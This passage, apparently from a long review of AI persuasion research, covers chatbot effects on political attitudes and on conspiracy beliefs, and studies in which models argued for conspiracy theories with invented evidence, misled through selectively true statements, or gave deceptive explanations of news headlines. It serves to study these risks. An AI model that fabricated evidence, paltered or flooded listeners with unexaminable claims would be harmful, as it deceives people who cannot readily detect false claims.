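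Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports nearly 4 points, which may refer to Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, a group it describes as especially responsive. According to Brewminate, candidate ratings shifted more before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, by about 10 points on average, and opinions on legalizing psychedelics shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. People had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump, so a chatbot probably had less new information to give them.

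The chatbots did more to win over a candidate's opponents than to strengthen existing support. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, which may fully explain this difference. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar pattern on issues such as housing and immigration, where conversations lowered people's confidence in their views even though some of the chatbots were instructed to raise it.

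Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were more persuasive when they talked about policy than about personality, and that supplying facts was among the most successful of 27 strategies. Most of the facts were accurate. However, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai suspect imbalances in what the models have learned. Whatever the cause, an instruction to be truthful did not give the two sides equally accurate advocates. Someone who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot had worse material to reason with, and no obvious way to tell. (How well a stricter truth constraint works against false claims is something Costello and colleagues tested with conspiracy theories.)

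Political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, as Vargiu and Nai note. That figure is hard to compare directly with effects on a 100-point preference scale, because a one-point shift on the scale does not mean that one voter in a hundred changed their vote. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) offers a better comparison, testing seven models against standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest effects and Grok the smallest.

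### Chatbots against champion debaters

If AI persuades by supplying information quickly, it should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed one of 10 UK policy stances with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

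The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

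The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat.

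This supports the idea that information is what persuades people, but slower and shorter messages also give people more time to think of objections. The unrestricted AI replied in under a second with almost 300 words, so some of its advantage might come from giving people more than they could examine. That would be a form of pressure even if each claim was relevant.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. These are only correlations, since nobody randomized which claims were false, but they are strong evidence against the idea that listeners will filter out errors by themselves.

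The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Inferring political behavior from changes in attitude is risky, though. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found sizable effects on behavior in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), but conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably change behavior more, and dense information was less effective at getting people to act.

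### How long the changes lasted

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) followed participants for one month in only the first of their three experiments, and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Lin and colleagues also checked after a month and found that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a loss of confidence that lasted for up to 21 days, the longest interval the study covers.

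The 2026 experiments followed people for much longer. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated their views again, 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked with the AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans.

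An effect of 2 points after so long is hard to explain as politeness or as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The AI's effect also faded no faster than the humans' did, which counts a little against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, since an effect produced that way should fade faster. But most of the change was gone. Political attitudes also seem to have drifted back more than conspiracy beliefs did. Rabb and colleagues found that about half the effect on antisemitic theories remained after five weeks, and Costello and colleagues found little decline over two months. One reason may be that people keep hearing the other side of a live political dispute but rarely meet anyone who argues for a conspiracy theory.

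None of these follow-ups asked people to explain or defend their new views, so they leave the grasp test open.

### Eight weeks of covert arguing

In all the trials so far, people had agreed to a conversation about a set topic, unlike in much ordinary chatbot use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

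Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world.

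The contrast is reassuring about one kind of imposed influence, because a company that quietly slanted its chatbot on a single policy might change few minds, at least over two months and among people who already had a view. The contrast also suggests that large effects depend on people's willingness to sit through an argument, which lets them object in a way that covert influence doesn't.

The open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise and then argue without revealing its aim. The two groups therefore differed in how much argument they got and how forceful it was, as well as in whether the aim was visible, so the comparison does not show that openness makes an argument more persuasive. Force alone can make a large difference. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models (2025)*, models instructed to argue for a side shifted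 people's positions, while the same models had no detectable effect when they only gave information.

A cleaner test would keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* comes closer to this. It used 60 policy stances, most of them chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them in the 2025 study. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing the AI's intent to persuade and its exact instructions, and this reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* also found that warning people makes AI less persuasive. Openness alone therefore seems to weaken AI persuasion, and some of the usual effect probably depends on people not knowing, or not thinking about, what the chatbot is trying to do.

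The field experiment also does not show how long the 21-point shift would last. The eight weeks were the period of exposure to the covert chatbot, not a follow-up after the open conversation. The experiment covered one economic policy, so it does not show whether covert influence would be stronger where people have no firm view and ask the AI for help with a decision.

In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 experts in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible options, and a separate coin flip for each decision determined which option the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, but the experts did not know that its preference had been assigned. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards,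 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

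## Experiments that remove one part of the dialogue at a time

People's explanations of a choice can leave out much of what influenced them, so a more direct way to apply the reasons test is to remove one part of the conversation and see whether the effect shrinks. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues did this in two experiments with American conspiracy believers.

Study 1 randomly assigned 1,290 people to eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4. The standard version closely followed the 2024 experiments, and each of the others changed one feature. In Study 2, 903 people had the standard dialogue with the newer GPT-5.2, read a single message it wrote in reply to their reasons, or chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Everyone rated their focal belief beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

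| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) | Ended below 50, among those who began above it |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | |
| Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Notice that the AI would try to change the person's mind | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Instruction to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 13.8 | 19.5% |
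| No mention of the person's evidence in the rated sentence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| First rating before the person described their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| Instruction to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| **Study 2** | | |
| Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 | 1.5% |

In Study 1, only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. Without them, belief fell about a third as far as in the standard dialogue. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since belief also fell slightly after the unrelated chat in Study 2. Costello and colleagues called the effect without facts and arguments null in an earlier abstract, which gave a sample of 1,297, but in the November 2026 version the fall is small and statistically significant.

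The single message in Study 2 had an estimated 79% of the effect of the whole dialogue, after subtracting the fall in belief that followed the unrelated chat. The difference between the message and the dialogue could be due to chance. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a conversation, although the back-and-forth may add something. Politeness is also a less likely explanation, because people who only read a message haven't talked with a patient partner they might want to avoid disappointing.

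Two of the versions in Study 1 tested the belief measure. Belief fell just as much when the statement people rated left out their own reasons for believing the theory, which is further evidence that they had come to doubt the theory itself.

Most versions produced similar results, but the estimates are imprecise. Each modified version had between 127 and 164 participants, so the researchers could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. They estimate a probability of at least 97% that each version with facts kept at least half the effect. Apparent neutrality, length or warmth could still contribute a few points, which would be too little to detect reliably with samples this small.

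The disclosure result is the least certain of these, and it matters most for the openness test. Belief fell by 1.8 points less when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the data are compatible with disclosure removing slightly more than half the effect. The notice was also a mixed message, because it still told participants to remember that "the AI is neutral and non-judgmental". The fuller disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* did reduce persuasion.

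### What the AI wrote when it could not argue

The prompt for the version without facts prohibited counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason, and instructed the model to make clear that it believed the theory was false. The model mostly used stories, metaphors and feelings. For example, it wrote about children's tales of hidden treasure to someone who thought the government was concealing the truth about UFOs. It appealed to empathy in 91% of its first messages, for instance for the victims of 9/11. Its messages built as much rapport as those in the standard dialogue, so a warm tone alone cannot explain the usual effect.

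The model sometimes argued despite instructions not to. It asked one person, who believed that an ancient group still controls society, to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine keeping one worldwide for centuries. This is a fairly good argument, and the person's rating fell from 75 to 50. Some of the 3.8-point fall may therefore come from arguments like this one.

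But the ban on reasons may also have made the AI a worse conversation partner than an ordinary friendly AI. About 24% of participants in this group complained that it was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other groups. Someone who describes their evidence and gets a metaphor in reply may feel brushed off. That irritation could explain part of the gap between the two versions, in which case the facts contributed less than the experiment suggests.

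It also removed several things at once, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. In the standard dialogue, 80% of first messages cited credible sources and 63% mentioned agreement among experts. Without facts, these shares dropped to 2% and 3%. Specific, checkable facts about events, records or physical evidence fell from about 12 per conversation to fewer than one. So the AI lost its good arguments, its large number of facts and its appearance of authority at the same time.

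### Transcripts and participants' explanations

Costello and colleagues tried to separate these ingredients by analyzing the transcripts. They had GPT-4o rate how heavily the AI's first message relied on each of 16 strategies, then grouped the strategies into five families. They compared conversations that had the same instructions and similar starting beliefs. Each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between conversations) in the use of factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief. Factual rebuttal includes presenting contrary evidence, offering alternative explanations and pointing out flaws in the person's logic. For citing sources and experts, the associated fall was 3.2 points. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear association with the fall.

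These figures are suggestive at best because nobody randomized how much rebuttal the AI used, and theories that are easy to rebut may also be easier for people to give up. The association with sources and experts is also hard to interpret, because an expert's finding can be good evidence, but listeners may also accept a claim because an impressive name is attached to it.

After the final rating in Study 1, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and asked the others why they had not been persuaded. The first group mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. About 34% of participants in the versions with facts praised the evidence or reasoning, compared with 5% in the version without facts. Many in the second group also cared about evidence and complained of shallow answers or missing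 references, including one who wrote, "I wanted their sources."

These explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment. The researchers asked people what they had found persuasive about "the AI's comments", and that wording pointed them toward the content. A person who believed the AI because it seemed to know a lot would probably mention its facts too.

### Changing who seems to be speaking

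In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. After adding the data from Study 2, Costello and colleagues estimated an effect of 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI and 17.4 points among those with fairly high trust. But people who trust AI also differ in other ways from people who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what participants believe about the speaker.

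*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin and colleagues, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to and how human the model sounds. GPT-4o talked with 955 people, arguing in two rounds against either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". For half of each group, they also instructed the model to sound more human. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

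The word "expert" left some doubt about whether the speaker was human. In their comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A more serious limitation is that both labels suggest authority. Someone who defers to AI systems might defer just as readily to an expert, so the experiment shows that the effect does not depend on deference to machines in particular, but it cannot rule out deference to a speaker who seems well informed.

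In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) gave the supposed human speakers less impressive credentials and got a different result. Their 554 participants in the US and UK had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines, and each described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some knew they were debating it with an AI, while others thought they were debating it with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Both groups were talking to Claude Sonnet 4 with the same instructions. Compared with an unrelated chat, the debate reduced belief by 7.9 points when the speaker was labeled an AI and by 13.8 points when it was labeled human.

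Participants in that experiment also saw the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI. The researchers had expected the reverse, and they suggest that people may have become warier of chatbots, especially about health. However, they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If skeptical people are also harder to persuade, excluding them would exaggerate the advantage of the human label. Boissin and colleagues had kept such people in their main analysis.

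In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did more to undermine the source. GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Without a warning of bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.86 points, 28% less, among people who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party.

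The people who got this warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as partisan resistance. The warning may instead have made people check the arguments more carefully. In either case, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained even though participants had reason to distrust the speaker. Some sensitivity to the source is also reasonable, because a listener who can't check a fact has to decide whether the speaker is likely to have it right.

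### From "facts do the work" to "people reasoned"

In an interview in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin says the results challenge the idea that people are fundamentally irrational, because people are willing to update their beliefs when the arguments are strong. Costello and colleagues similarly conclude that many conspiracy believers respond to evidence much more than is usually assumed. Both conclusions go a step beyond the experiments. The experiments are good evidence that an effective message needs factual argument, but facts can change a mind in more than one way.

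Two claims the AI made in *Just the Facts* illustrate the difference. One was that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave can see at once why a rod would matter. The other was that, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, steel in the World Trade Center reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. This is relevant only because steel loses strength well below that temperature. Someone who doesn't know that may still be impressed by the number and the name of the institute.

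Psychologists have studied this distinction since the 1980s with Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, and their attitudes change if they find the arguments good. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that require little thought, such as the speaker's apparent expertise. People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out, they are more motivated when buying a house than when buying detergent.

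In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with either strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by either famous athletes or ordinary citizens. Argument quality mattered more to students with a stake in the product, and the endorser mattered more to students without one. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had already combined strong and weak arguments with different sources in the same way in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*.

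The number of arguments can also be a cue. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that people who seemed to rely on shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three, as reported in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985). Anyone can see that a message makes many points, but judging whether they are good takes effort and often some knowledge of the subject.

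A debunking dialogue gives people some motivation to think, because they choose the theory themselves and describe their reasons for believing it. It is less clear that they can judge the reply. In the standard dialogue in Study 1, GPT-4 wrote about 1,200 words and made 26 factual claims, often on technical subjects. The two routes can work together, so participants might well have weighed the claims they understood and taken the rest as a sign that the AI knew its subject.

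### Quality, number and authority

No version in *Just the Facts* fully separates the quality of the facts from their number. The version with short replies comes closest. In it, the AI wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, but the effect was no smaller. In Study 2, the single message contained about 19 claims and the full dialogue 44. These comparisons suggest that once there are many facts, adding more helps little. But about 18 claims is twice the number in Petty and Cacioppo's longer message, so even the short replies would have impressed someone who judged a message by how many claims it made.

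The transcripts give some further reason to doubt that the quantity of information explains the effect. Across 1,963 conversations from both studies, belief did not fall further when the AI made more specific, checkable claims, whereas in the political experiments higher information density went with more persuasion. Within the standard dialogue in Study 1, first messages that GPT-4o rated higher on factual rebuttal tended to contain fewer specific claims. Larger changes in belief apparently went with messages that answered the person better.

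Belief also fell further when inferences made up a larger share of the AI's claims. One example is the claim that thousands of people would have had to keep a fake moon landing secret for over 50 years, which a listener can judge with ordinary knowledge of people. The association was weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers used the number of inferences instead. It is still one of the better signs in the data that people were following an argument.

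Another sign is that people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence changed their minds more. In Study 1 of the 2024 experiments, the effect was about 12 points for people fairly low in this trait and 20 for those fairly high. But the researchers measured the trait 12 days after the conversation, and some people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds. The statistical evidence for the difference is also weak by one of the researchers' own measures.

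A better test would independently vary the quality, number and authority of the arguments. It wouldn't need a live conversation, since a single message has most of the effect. For several popular conspiracy theories, researchers could write messages with strong or weak arguments, three or twenty of them, with or without attribution to named experts and institutions. Combining these options gives eight kinds of message. Every statement could be true, so researchers wouldn't need to mislead participants. The rod in the flag would be a strong argument against the theory that the moon landing was faked, and the year NASA was founded would be a weak one. Nearly a quarter of the claims in the standard dialogue were background of this kind, for instance that Kennedy and Lee Harvey Oswald were taken to the same hospital.

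Specialists who don't know the experiment's purpose should judge which arguments are strong. Persuasion researchers have often chosen strong arguments by testing which ones people find convincing, but a convincing argument can be unsound. If participants weigh the facts, three strong arguments should persuade them more than twenty weak ones, and adding more weak arguments should have little effect. If they go by quantity, twenty weak arguments should persuade them nearly as much as twenty strong ones. If they go by authority, famous names should help weak arguments at least as much as strong ones.

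This experiment would not show whether the listener can tell true facts from invented ones. A person might reason well from a false claim, and listeners in the political experiments seldom noticed when a claim was false.

### Why lasting change is weak evidence of reasoning

In 2024, Costello and colleagues also treated the lasting effect as a sign that people had taken in the arguments. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, careful thought generally produces longer-lasting attitudes. But the reverse inference, from a lasting attitude to careful thought, works only if little else makes a belief last.

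Research on misinformation shows that lasting influence isn't a reliable sign that someone has good reasons for a belief. In a well-known type of experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one says that the closet was empty. Many people go on blaming the paint when they explain the smoke or the explosions, even if they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One common explanation is that the correction leaves people without a cause for the fire, so they fall back on the paint.

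Belief in conspiracy theories often persists despite correction. Costello and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, in which corrections of conspiracy theories and related misinformation usually had modest effects, and often smaller ones or none among committed believers. Nobody takes this persistence as evidence that people reached their beliefs by careful reasoning, so it would be inconsistent to treat a new belief's lasting two months as such evidence just because the new belief is true.

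In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a corrective conversation reversed false beliefs that an AI had just talked people into. How long a belief lasts probably depends largely on what people hear afterwards. Facts also seem to be central to AI persuasion in politics, yet only about two-fifths of that effect remained after a month in the large UK study. If the same kind of influence can last in one setting and fade in another, its persistence is weak evidence of how carefully people thought.

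Researchers would learn more from durability if they compared it across versions of the dialogue. The model predicts that a change produced by strong arguments should outlast an equally large one produced by superficial cues. *Just the Facts* has no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the small effect of stories and empathy faded sooner than the effect of facts. The model also predicts that a carefully considered belief should better withstand new arguments from the other side. The follow-ups in the 2024 experiments didn't test this, because nobody tried to persuade participants to return to their old theory before asking for another rating.

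## Experiments in which the AI argues for a false claim

In nearly all the trials on conspiracy beliefs, the AI argued that a theory was false and was usually right, so those trials can't show whether being right made it more persuasive. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue both sides in four studies with 3,996 American adults, published in 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a debunking dialogue or to a promoting dialogue (which they call "bunking"), in which the AI argued that the theory was true. The two prompts differed only in the side the model had to take. In three of the four studies, the researchers prompted the model to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and the researchers warned them in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate.

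Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers kept only people who rated the AI's summary of the theory between 25 and 75. Someone who already rates a theory at 95 has almost no room to move up, so a test on firm believers would make promotion look weak whatever the AI wrote. Unsure people have room to move in both directions, so the effects of arguing for and against a theory can be compared. However, the results give little evidence about whether an AI could talk a firm skeptic into a theory or make a believer more certain.

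None of the studies had a control group that held an unrelated conversation, so the results are just differences between ratings before and after. The missing control matters less here than in the trials with firm believers, because ratings that start in the middle of the scale have no strong tendency to drift one way. But even a small general drift would make either promoting or debunking look more effective, so a gap of a point or two between them is little evidence of a real difference.

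### As persuasive for a theory as against it

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points after a dialogue promoting it and fell by 12.1 points after one debunking it. In Study 2, 814 people talked with OpenAI's then-standard GPT-4o, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. In neither study could the researchers detect a difference between the size of the rise and the size of the fall, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference to how well the model promoted conspiracy theories.

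This is bad news for the optimist. On average, the truth had no advantage that the researchers could measure.

Conspiracy theories aren't always false, however, and one of the common topics, the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, is still in dispute. But across the four studies, the instruction to promote or debunk made the most difference for the false claim that 9/11 was an "inside job". The promoting and debunking dialogues left people an estimated 38.7 points apart on that claim. This gap combines the effects of both dialogues, so it doesn't show how much came from promotion.

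The conversations were also short, which gave participants little time to discover that a claim was false. In the first two studies, the median conversation lasted between five and six minutes, and participants typically wrote four or five messages totaling about 120 words. Few people push back very hard in 120 words, so these studies are a weak test of the optimist's expectation that persistent objections would expose a bad case. Longer conversations, or ones with time to look things up, might still favor the truth.

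### The truth constraint

In Study 3, the researchers no longer allowed the AI to invent evidence. They told the standard GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and that it should aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. With this constraint, among the study's 818 participants, the promoting dialogue raised belief by only 4.55 points, while the debunking dialogue lowered it by 10.98, about as much as before.

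In 14.8% of the promoting dialogues, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these dialogues. In the rest, it argued for the theory as instructed, but its effect was only 64% as large as in Study 2.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues say the constraint worked largely by making the model refuse or change sides, but their numbers suggest a more even split. If belief fell by 14.4 points in 14.8% of the conversations and still rose by 4.55 points overall, it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the others. So the constraint would have reduced the effect from about 12 points to 8 even if the model had always argued the side it was assigned. Weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the total reduction.

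The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the constrained and unconstrained models in separate studies, without randomly assigning people between them, and did not preregister Study 3. Its participants were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies. Still, debunking worked about equally well in all three studies, and age was not reliably linked to how much people's beliefs changed, so the constraint is the most likely cause of the difference.

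An operator who wants to mislead people can leave this safeguard out. It is more useful to an operator who wants to persuade honestly, but even then inaccuracies can remain, as Vargiu and Nai noted of the election experiments (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

### True statements and a false conclusion

The model could promote conspiracy theories even when it had to tell the truth. To find out why, the researchers checked its claims with a series of AI models. One split the conversations into separate claims, and others picked out the concrete, checkable ones that supported the assigned side. A model with web search then scored each of these from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

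In Study 1, 26.5% of the claims in the promoting dialogues were false by this standard, compared with 11.8% in the debunking dialogues. So a model with permission to lie and no safeguards still argued mostly with claims the checker did not count as false. Belief also rose in the quarter of promoting dialogues with the highest average accuracy, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

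The model was apparently paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues distinguish between an argument's local truth, whether each statement in it is true, and its global truth, whether its conclusion is true. An argument can be locally true and globally false if it includes suggestive facts but omits the context that would explain them. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose an AI is trying to persuade someone that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. It can truthfully say that manufacturers use processes called lyophilization and chromatography, but omit that nobody has found significant greenhouse gas emissions from either.

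In Study 2, the most accurate promoting dialogues were nearly as persuasive as the average one, so removing false claims should not have weakened promotion much. Yet promotion was clearly weaker in Study 3, where the model was instructed to be truthful, even when it stayed on its assigned side. The instruction may have led it to add context and qualifications, which would make the whole argument more honest and not only the individual claims. This is a guess based on about a hundred conversations per study, and those conversations may also have involved theories with more real evidence behind them. Researchers could test it by telling one model to use only true claims, and another to also mention the main facts against its case.

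A rule that also covered omissions would do more for openness, because it would give the listener much of what they need to reject the argument.

### Four newer models

In Study 4, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, each with its normal safeguards. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

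| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When the researchers told the models to debunk, belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. So Claude was somewhat better at promoting, Gemini was better at debunking, and Grok was about equally good at both. These newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, perhaps partly because they wrote about 2,600 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o.

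GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it had instructions to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people assigned to a promoting dialogue came to believe the theory less. Similar people moved 16 to 23 points toward a theory when they talked with another company's model, so the listeners themselves don't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 shows that developers can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but three of the four companies had not done so. All four have since released newer models.

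Among the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, while Gemini made the most and had the smallest. These models differ in many other ways, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the political experiments' finding that false claims did not make an AI more persuasive.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

An AI that argues for a theory also gives a verdict on it, so some listeners may follow the verdict and ignore the reasons. Danry and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 589 Americans. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI, and could then change the rating. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an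 older OpenAI model. One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's deceptive explanation called this true and described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a deceptive verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict accounted for about 70% of the combined effect.

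Deference plays a much larger role here than in *Just the Facts*, where most of the effect disappeared when the AI had to argue without facts. This is probably because people in the debunking trials were discussing a theory they believed and had thought about, while someone who reads an unfamiliar headline has little to weigh against what the AI says. If so, a chatbot's influence is more likely to be earned on subjects where people already have reasons for their views.

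Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as fake news often is. A simpler possibility is that people often lean toward the right answer before they get feedback, so an honest AI mostly agrees with them and gives them little reason to change their ratings, while a deceptive one contradicts them. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it is weak evidence that lies are more convincing than the truth.

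The most encouraging result concerns logically valid explanations, which the researchers defined as those that would guarantee the AI's verdict if they were true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes an example of an invalid explanation. A headline said that the news channel Newsmax planned to expand to profit from support for Donald Trump. The explanation said the channel had supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true without Newsmax planning any expansion.

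When a deceptive explanation defended a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was logically invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. So people sometimes notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, which they can check without outside knowledge. But this doesn't help them against a valid argument from a false premise. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive feedback.

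The experiment measured only immediate changes after a line or two of feedback, so it can't show how such explanations would work in a conversation. The 2024 version gives larger totals, 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings, because it includes a second group who rated trivia. The researchers got the facts wrong in one printed example from that group. They listed as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and labeled as *deceptive* the correct explanation that it is bright orange.

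### Signs that the truth has some advantage

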